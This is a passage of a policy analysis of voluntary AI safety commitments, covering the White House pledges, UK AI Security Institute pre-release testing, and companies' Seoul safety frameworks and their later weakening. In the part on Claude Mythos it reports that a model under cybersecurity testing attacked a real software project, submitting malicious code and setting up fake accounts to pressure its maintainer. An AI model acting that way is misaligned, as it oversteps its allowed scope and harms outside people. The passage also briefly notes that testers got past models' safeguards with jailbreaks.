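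These scores describe the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, later found in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that more companies were evaluating their models for serious risks, although the outside reviewers were not truly independent. But by July 2026 the institute was reporting that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

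### Do the scores follow visibility?

The table shows how many companies earned the point on nine of the 30 indicators. Most of the figures are in the published paper, but the count for safety evaluations comes from the longer version by Wang and colleagues, which gives a reason for each score.

| What the company had to show | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for safety standards | 16 (100%) |
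| It reports what its model can do | 16 (100%) |
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 (43.8%) |
| It reports its safety evaluations | 5 (31.3%) |
| Its red-teaming covers all the listed risks | 2 (12.5%) |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 (12.5%) |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (6.3%) |
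| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 (0%) |

Much of the variation in scores seems to depend on how visible an action is to outsiders. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up, and membership is easy to announce and confirm. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The averages for whole commitments fit the same pattern, at 92.2% for watermarking, 34.4% for outside reports of flaws, and about 17% for the security of model weights.

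But the scoring method would produce a gradient like this even if every company had kept every promise. It counts only what companies publish, so anything they normally keep private will score badly. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because its documents didn't show that they covered the right risks. A company would also get no point for briefing an intelligence agency in confidence. The companies had promised to publish almost nothing except the reports on new models.

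Companies have the most reason to be secretive about how they secure model weights, because publishing the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each of the three points, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn it, so the others could probably say more without harm. The low score shows that most companies said nothing about their security, but it is weak evidence that their security was poor.

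The published paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. According to the longer version, the figures differ because Palantir received all three points by default, since to the researchers' knowledge it didn't develop frontier models. Without those points the average is 16.7%, which is a better measure of what companies had shown.

Defaults inflate the watermarking score much more. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, and they received full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment, though by a smaller margin. Apple was the exception among the eight, with 0%.

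The score for outside reports of flaws is too low for a different reason. Companies promised to set up bounties *or* to include AI systems in their existing ones, but the researchers scored these as two separate indicators. Adobe kept the promise by adding its image generator to an existing bounty, yet got half marks. By my count of the scores in the longer version, eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two, so 50% kept the promise as written. The other eight can't claim to have kept it privately, because a bounty only works if people know about it.

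The commitment to report on new models offers a cleaner test, because companies promised publication itself. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities sell products. Only five, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, reported their safety evaluations. The exception for results that would be irresponsible to disclose hardly explains why the other eleven had no qualifying report, though the scope clause might excuse some of them.

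Two results count against the idea that companies simply scored higher on more visible commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although doing so would cost little and bring good publicity. Companies also averaged only 35% on the commitment on cancer, climate change and education, the same as on red-teaming, although it was the most press-friendly of the eight. Strict scoring partly explains these low scores. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point because the fund covered AI's capabilities and not its limitations or impact. Still, commercial benefit seems to predict the scores at least as well as visibility to voters does.

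### A test of the reporting channels

In February 2024, a small study by Jones, *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?*, checked what companies did as well as what they published. Jones looked at how an outsider could report a flaw to each company and sent test reports to see what happened. The scoring drew on promises to both the American and British governments. Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, and Stability AI scored 1.

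Most companies did badly at a very easy task. A company that listed an email address and answered the messages would have earned 17 points and a place in the top five. Companies handled ordinary security holes better than flaws in a model's behaviour. Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, and it was always a simple email address, so inability or cost can't explain why a safety contact was harder to find.

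This was one person's test at one moment, and a low score didn't necessarily mean a broken promise to the White House, which had asked for bounties, not a contact address. The scores depend heavily on what is measured. Nvidia got a perfect score from Jones but a zero for outside reports of flaws from Wang and colleagues, who looked for bounties. OpenAI got full marks from Wang and colleagues but 12 out of 20 from Jones.

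Researchers also disagreed about whether OpenAI's bounty covered its models at all. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety work, said in July 2024 that it didn't, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and colleagues, citing a 2023 document, credited OpenAI with including them. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but the commitment was worded so vaguely that they arguably still complied.

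### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments. The first is to make them more precise by stating each commitment's goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable. More precision would help with a promise like "protect children", but the 2023 text was already quite precise about which dangers red-teaming should cover, and only two companies showed that they had covered them all.

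They also want governments to tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the industry. Asking a company to strengthen its protection of model weights makes little sense if it has few weights to protect. The White House did better in its September 2024 commitments on sexual abuse images, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties that reflected their platforms.

Finally, the public should be able to verify what companies have done. Six months after signing, each company could publish a report that lists its actions on every commitment and explains which of them it would have taken anyway. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its promises. A company's own account isn't enough, though. Meta claimed to have met the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Public reports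 are also less suitable for some promises. A confidential inspection of how a company secures its model weights would reveal more than a public report, with less risk.

### The missing follow-up

The White House asked for many less visible conditions and companies agreed to them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments seldom ask for such conditions. But the commitments included no way to check whether companies kept them. The published documents don't show whether officials asked for monitoring and the companies refused, or whether nobody raised it.

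The omission in July 2023 has reasonable explanations. The administration was still drafting its executive order on AI, and the United States didn't yet have an AI safety institute to read any reports. Officials also described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, so they may have expected a regulator to take over the checking. Speed had some value too, and several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they came faster than legislation could.

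These explanations are weaker a year later, when the institute existed and Congress had not passed a law to replace the promises. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also shown that the government could compel some reporting. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety test results. That duty overlapped with some of the commitments but not others, such as the bounties. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that federal agencies had completed every task due under the order, and described the results at length. It also announced that Apple had signed the commitments, but gave no account of what the other 15 companies had done. Officials needed no legal power to ask the companies for a progress report on all eight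 promises, as the Brennan Center did by email. The announcement of a new signature without a progress report is the part of this case that best fits legibility bias, although officials may have been following up in private, and the reporting duty in the executive order was itself a less visible condition.

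## Britain's promise of testing before release

In his speech opening London Tech Week in June 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). The White House announced its eight commitments about five weeks later.

Sunak described the companies' commitment in a single sentence, whereas the White House published a text that researchers later divided into 30 indicators. His sentence promised "early or priority access" to models. "Early" access suggests that officials would see a model before customers did, but "priority" access could mean only generous use of a model already on sale, and the "or" let each company choose. Sunak didn't specify a number of days or how much of a model's internals officials would see.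 A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

The rest of Sunak's speech was easier to picture. He talked about £100 million for a taskforce of AI safety experts and a global summit that Britain would host later that year.

### What companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

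The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In his closing remarks, Sunak announced what he called a landmark agreement between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. The published record of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. It is a chair's statement, Britain's summary of what the participants had concluded, rather than a contract between them.

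The participants were eleven governments (counting the European Union as one) and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). They accepted that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, so Sunak didn't invent the idea of early testing. But no clause requires a company to give anyone a model before release, or specifies how long testers would have or what they could do with the results.

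The government described the outcome in several ways at the time.

| Version | What it committed people to |
|---|---|
| Chair's statement | Participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing |
| Government's summary of the statement | Participants "have agreed to collaborate on testing" |
| Sunak's closing remarks | Governments and companies will work together on testing new models before release |
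| Press release on the new institute | The institute "will carefully test" new kinds of frontier AI before and after release |

The summary comes from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduces the statement. Someone who read only that page would have thought the promise was firmer than it is in the statement itself. In another press release, the government kept close to the text, writing that participants had agreed governments have a role in seeing that external testing happens.

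In the statement, governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". This clause received little attention but became important three years later. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so on this wording the US government had the main responsibility for their models. Britain's position relied on two weaker passages. One said that governments of countries where companies deploy a model remained responsible for protecting their citizens, and the other said that governments planned to share test results with those countries when they could do so safely. Britain had a better claim to test Google DeepMind's models because the company has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

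### An institute with almost no powers

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the last day of the summit by making the existing taskforce permanent. The institute's first job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to build a process for testing the powerful models expected in 2024 before companies released them. Seven technology executives supplied supportive quotations, but none promised the institute a model to test. Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute, and Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to working with it.

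The government disclosed the institute's limits in a paper for Parliament, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), but not in the press release. According to the paper, the institute was not a regulator, would exchange information with companies voluntarily, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It would not certify any system as safe, because evaluations might miss things. The paper also gave a good reason for having a public tester. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results.

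Ministers publicised the institute's purpose far more than its lack of power, which again supports the mildest claim about legibility. It is harder to show that they should have secured firm access first, because Britain would have had almost nobody to test the companies' unreleased models if they had been delivered in the week of Sunak's speech. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), the responsible department had one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, arrived in June 2023. Within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

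### The dispute of 2024

In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had not given the institute access to their models before release. By this account, Sunak's agreement had largely failed within six months. Others replied that the companies couldn't have broken such a commitment because nobody had written it down.

The reply is correct about Bletchley Park, because the chair's statement contains no promise of access. A company could have agreed to all of it and still released its next model without telling the institute. The reply is weaker for the London Tech Week speech, in which Sunak named three companies and said they had made a commitment. If he described their promise accurately, they had some obligation to the government. But a company that gave officials generous use of a released model could argue that it had met the "priority" half of the promise.

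In the institute's progress report the following month, Hogarth wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, as the chancellor had already announced in that spring's budget. He didn't name the model or its developer. He also reported "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release and promised more details later.

Politico's report and Hogarth's can both be true, because testing one model from one developer leaves most laboratories untested. The progress report also shows that the institute could be open about models already on the market but not yet about the early test. Its first published results came from released models and covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous behaviour. They showed that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the models' safeguards. Voters had to take the early test on trust, which is why MPs were asking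 that year for a list of models and a summary of the findings.

The record improved in November and December 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies had by then signed testing agreements with the American institute, so Britain doesn't deserve all the credit. But the reports named the models and described the tests, and they show that at least two of Sunak's three companies eventually did roughly what he had said they would.

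### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and said that the model beat its competitors by wide margins. It did not publish a model card at release, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

By then Google had also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to report publicly on their models' risks and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking that promise. Their open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the lawmakers also objected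 that the company would not confirm whether UK AISI had tested the model.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson told Nolan that UK AISI was among the outside bodies that check its models for safety, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The spokesperson thus confirmed that the institute had tested the model but did not say when. The reply would be true even if the institute had received the model a month after the public did.

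The date matters because Google first offered the model as a "preview". Anyone could use it, but the company could say that the finished version was still to come. A test in April would count as testing before release only if "release" means the finished version. The lawmakers seem to have spotted this problem, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. They also asked it to publish its evaluations on a fixed timetable and to name the outside testers for each release, with the exact dates of their work.

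Sixty politicians signed these requests for less visible conditions even though no accident had happened. This counts against the view that politicians care only about what voters notice, although signing a letter is easy and Mayhew would probably have called it position taking. The lawmakers had no access to the institute's records, but the government knew when its institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could have settled the matter by stating the date, unless it had agreed to keep it confidential.

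### Three memoranda

During 2025 the Labour government signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the companies that Sunak had named two years earlier. The memoranda set out areas for cooperation and aren't legally binding. The first, with Anthropic, came on 14 February, the day the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's followed in July and Google DeepMind's in December. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models.

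| Company | Investment | Public services | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No sum | Explore how its Claude models could help government agencies | Continue working with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | Explore investment in data centres and other infrastructure, with no sum | Look for uses in areas such as justice, defence and education | Develop the sharing of technical information with UK AISI |
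| Google DeepMind | An automated science laboratory in Britain in 2026, with no sum | Priority access to scientific models for British researchers, and possible uses in education and government | Joint safety research with UK AISI, including access to company models and data |

The investment column is only slightly more precise than the testing column. The gap would probably be much wider if the government had bargained hard for visible results and neglected the rest. The laboratory is the easiest item in the table to check because it has a country and a year. The other investment clauses are about as loose as those on testing, and none contains a figure that a reporter could have put in a headline. OpenAI's best-known British project, Stargate UK, came in a separate announcement two months after its memorandum.

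The clauses on public services mostly commit the two sides to explore possibilities. This may reflect procurement law more than weak bargaining, since a government can't promise a contract to one supplier before others can compete. A company also has a commercial interest in these clauses, because a ministry that tries out a model may later pay for it.

The testing clauses, which rely on an existing relationship, are vague in a different way. None specifies how many days before release the institute will receive a model or whether it can inspect its internals. Google DeepMind's version goes furthest because it covers access to models and data, though mainly for safety research rather than for checking each new product. This memorandum also uses "priority access", Sunak's phrase from 2023, to describe a benefit for scientists.

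The working terms may be in confidential agreements between the companies and the institute, and readers can't tell from the memoranda whether those agreements are strong or weak. The terms were not always generous in practice, since UK AISI had only a short time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A published minimum of, say, ten working days would have given the institute a public commitment to cite.

### Claude Mythos and the White House

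In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it decided not to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. "Testing before release" hardly describes this, since there was no public release. But Britain got access it couldn't have bought as an ordinary customer, to a model that governments badly wanted to understand.

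The institute had about 100 employees by then and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British testers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had examined, and had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They passed such findings to the companies, which tried to fix the problems and reported back. In effect, the companies got a skilled team of attackers for free, which gave them a reason to cooperate even though no law required it. They still withheld a good deal from the institute, including any information about how the top models had been trained.

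Access also brings risks. In July 2026, the institute was running cybersecurity tests on a later model, Mythos 5, when the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The attack did no real-world harm, and the institute has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests.

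The American government had meanwhile begun to treat these models as a matter of national security. In June it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, which in practice shut out foreign users. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of testing before a release.

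Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, noted that the institute did test OpenAI's Astra model in the same week. The problem therefore seemed at first to concern only one company. Asked about it, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A voter would not have learned from this answer that Britain had just lost access to the company's most powerful model, but the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap.

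On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the official reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company would comment. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) connected the request to the administration's wider worries about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models.

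The official's argument resembles the Bletchley Park clause under which each government is responsible for models developed in its own country. Sunak's account of the agreement ruled out an American veto, but the published text did not.

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models. If so, British testers could still have examined the commercial versions, though guardrails and usage limits would have made the testing less informative. They could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, because nobody in Britain could get access to it.

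The White House reversed its position in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the institute could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this a big win for Britain. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in The Straits Times, described the change more narrowly, saying that American developers *can* now share models with Britain without getting into trouble with the administration. Access again depended on each company's goodwill, as it had the previous summer.

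Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days by the time of the reversal, though the interruption looks shorter if measured by the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. Because the model can find security flaws quickly, 40 days is long enough for the most useful period of testing to pass.

### Did the institute help or hide the problem?

This case supports the idea of legibility bias if we consider only events up to the end of 2023. Within two days, the government obtained a summit, a statement with famous names attached and the world's first AI safety institute. The access that the institute needed rested only on a sentence in a speech and a non-binding statement. Ministers then described the result as firmer than it was, although they had a reason to get the wording right: a company that reads "recognised the importance" knows it has promised very little.

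By 2026 the same institute had become the main reason Britain got any access. In Mani and Mukand's model, a visible good and a less visible one compete for the same resources, but here the visible one, the institute, helped to produce the less visible one, access. The institute hired people who could test a frontier model in days, and the companies found their work useful. Governments also kept funding it through two changes of prime minister, although it keeps much of its research private and so gives ministers little to announce. A government that wanted only the publicity of launching the institute could have let its budget shrink after 2023.

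The shortage of staff explains this sequence well. If staffing limits access, access should deepen as an institute hires, and UK AISI went from one unnamed model in early 2024 to Claude Mythos in 2026 while its staff grew severalfold. The rising danger of the models complicates this explanation, because it gave Anthropic its own reason to seek outside testers in April 2026. Australia, Canada, France, Japan and others have similar institutes, but none of them received Mythos then, so opening an institute is evidently not enough. An institute's budget and staff are public, and although they are less newsworthy than its launch, they give voters a better idea of whether it will matter.

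Three years of growing expertise did not protect Britain when the White House intervened, as critics of the arrangement can fairly point out. They often conclude that the institute needs a statutory right to test models. That would help with companies that want to sell in Britain but would rather skip the test. It might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, and a company facing both a British testing law and a conflicting American security order would probably obey the American order. A firmer promise from Anthropic in 2023 or 2025 would have faced the same obstacle. In September, Britain lacked an understanding with the US government, and the Bletchley statement, which deferred to the country of development, had not provided one.

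Narayan's lobbying is the best evidence of a British minister working for a less visible condition. He reportedly lobbied in private, and he sought something most voters had never heard of. But the loss of access had been in the newspapers since early September and had become an embarrassment between allies by the end of the month, so a minister who cared only about credit would also have wanted it fixed. To tell whether ministers wanted the access itself or only the credit, we would have to know what they did in the first days of September, after Anthropic had withheld the model and before the Financial Times found out.

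## Company pledges at the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits

The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 ended with a statement on testing that committed no company to anything specific. Six months later in Seoul, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to agree to a much more demanding text. The largest announcements at the next two summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, were about investment.

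| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies' safety promises** | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, and hold back any model that stays above them despite safeguards | No new joint promise | Publish data on how people use AI, and test models in more languages |
| **Investment totals** | None in the commitments | €109 billion for France, about €200 billion for Europe | More than $200 billion for India |
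| **New bodies** | A plan for a network of safety institutes | The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies, and Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects | A Google climate technology centre, in partnership with the government |
| **Dated or measurable** | Frameworks due by the Paris summit | The sums | The sums, with end dates from 2028 to 2035 |
| **Delivery** | 12 of 20 signatories had published by November 2025 | Spending not established | Too early to judge most of the money |

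### What companies promised in Seoul

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the framework, the company sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It has to explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also describes the safeguards it will use and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.

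Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Tests show that a new model can do this, but a filter blocks the dangerous answers. If the company judges the filter reliable, it can release the model. If testers keep getting past the filter and the company has no better safeguard, it must hold the model back. The Seoul text improved on the White House's eight commitments of 2023, which required tests but didn't specify what a company should do after a bad result.

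The pledge's main weakness is that the company both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. A company can therefore keep its promise by choosing a high threshold or estimating its safeguards generously. Under the pledge, companies should consult their home governments on thresholds "as appropriate", and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them.

Any journalist could check whether a company had published its framework by the deadline. It is much harder to check whether the company acts on its thresholds, because one that quietly decides a worrying test result is inconclusive may never have to tell anyone. Companies did promise to report publicly on how they were implementing their frameworks, but they can leave out anything that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

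According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Two years later, companies were still setting their own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes these as ad hoc and poorly justified, although the companies' Seoul pledges had called for an explanation of each.

### Who met the deadline

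The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, graded all 16 original signatories and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, draws on the Midas Project's tracker and divides the ten into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short.

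The British government had meanwhile been collecting more signatures. On 7 February, three days before the deadline, it added new companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The update note mentions only the new names. Similarly, when the White House announced Apple's signature in 2024, it did not report on the other companies' progress.

By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the French company Mistral and China's Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name Zhipu, still hadn't published their frameworks, which had been due at the Paris summit.

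The visible part required very little of some companies. Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed before the Seoul summit. Other companies did change their behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. The deadline is a plausible reason for that timing, though European rules that refer to such frameworks were also coming. Some of these companies might well not have written a framework without a deadline.

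### What the frameworks contained

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by adopting practices that other AI companies already used. Low scores are still unsurprising, because industries like aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods.

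The frameworks were weakest on the most demanding parts of the Seoul commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without giving a way to measure them. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and often didn't say who would decide. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so a company with careful staff but poor documents would do badly. But the written commitments matter most to a government that wants to hold a company to them. The Seoul text said it should be possible to assess whether a company had breached a threshold, and thresholds this vague often don't allow that.

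### How companies changed their frameworks

Companies can revise their frameworks at any time, and the Seoul text allows their approaches to "evolve" provided they tell the public and give their reasons. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies and recorded whether each had been strengthened, weakened, moved or dropped. For every change that mattered, it then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would know about it.

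Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these are counted as strengthening changes, the share of all changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment falls to about 48%.

Companies published accounts of eight revisions, but these accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes. The figure falls to 30% if an account gets credit for mentioning the right type of commitment without saying what happened to it. Under the stricter standard, the accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which seems inconsistent with its promise in Seoul to explain changes.

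A reader could miss changes to a company's commitments, as two examples show. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this in its 12-item list of changes.

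Zhu's percentages are less certain than they look. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Zhu does not infer motive, because people who write such lists may simply describe the parts they worked on.

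### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The most important revision came on 24 February 2026, three days after governments released the New Delhi declaration, when Anthropic updated its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 dropped a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Stronger protections that Anthropic had promised to adopt on its own, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry.

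Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly on safety, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest protections alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

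The old commitment was never as firm as it seemed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people took the promise to be unconditional, and Anthropic didn't correct them. The company got more credit than the text justified because the pledge to pause was much easier to see than the exception.

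Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, invoke the footnote and play down the added risk, or admit that it probably wouldn't pause. They prefer the third. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The goals aren't binding, and outside reviewers examine the reports only in narrow circumstances. The old pledge also had a value that a report can't replace, because a company that broke it by releasing a model would have faced a public scandal.

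Anthropic acted on one of its thresholds in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. It did this as a precaution, without being sure that the models had crossed the threshold. This is evidence that a company can carry out the less visible part of a framework when the burden is bearable.

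Whether version 3.0 is compatible with the Seoul commitments is debatable. The promise not to deploy a model above the thresholds has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic can argue that it changed its approach and publicly explained why, as the commitments allow. But if a company may change the threshold, the safeguards and the consequence of crossing the threshold, it has promised little more than to explain itself. Anthropic's explanation was long, but by Zhu's strict standard it left out 58 of the 86 changes that mattered.

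### The 2026 review and Mistral's objection

In its AI Safety Index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the new terms depend on what competitors do. One reviewer warned that if every company may relax its rules when a rival does, the rules can weaken across the whole industry.

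For the index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

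This method works better for comparing companies than for proving that one broke a promise. The institute has to assume that companies' statements are true. Its main evidence that Anthropic had put most of its framework into practice, for example, was Anthropic's answer to the survey. The institute also can't always tell a secretive company from a careless one. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

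Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models. Its customers can download a model's weights and add their own safeguards, so Mistral has less control over the finished product than a company that runs its own chatbot. It also argued that open models let outsiders check decisions that a few powerful companies would otherwise make in private. The objection has some merit where reviewers grade a company on safeguards that its customers are supposed to add. But it doesn't explain the missing framework, because a company that releases open models can still publish its thresholds. Such a company also has more reason to decide in advance which models are too dangerous to release, since it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

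### Paris: investment takes over

France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and added topics such as jobs and culture to the programme. The day before it opened, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France. On the opening day, 70 European companies pledged to spend €150 billion on AI through the EU AI Champions Initiative, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then announced a €200 billion investment fund.

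The two European figures, €150 billion and €200 billion, are probably mostly the same money. The European Policy Centre describes the initiative as combining the companies' €150 billion with €58 billion of public funds, which comes to about €200 billion. The headline figures from the summit add up to €459 billion, but much of that is probably counted twice.

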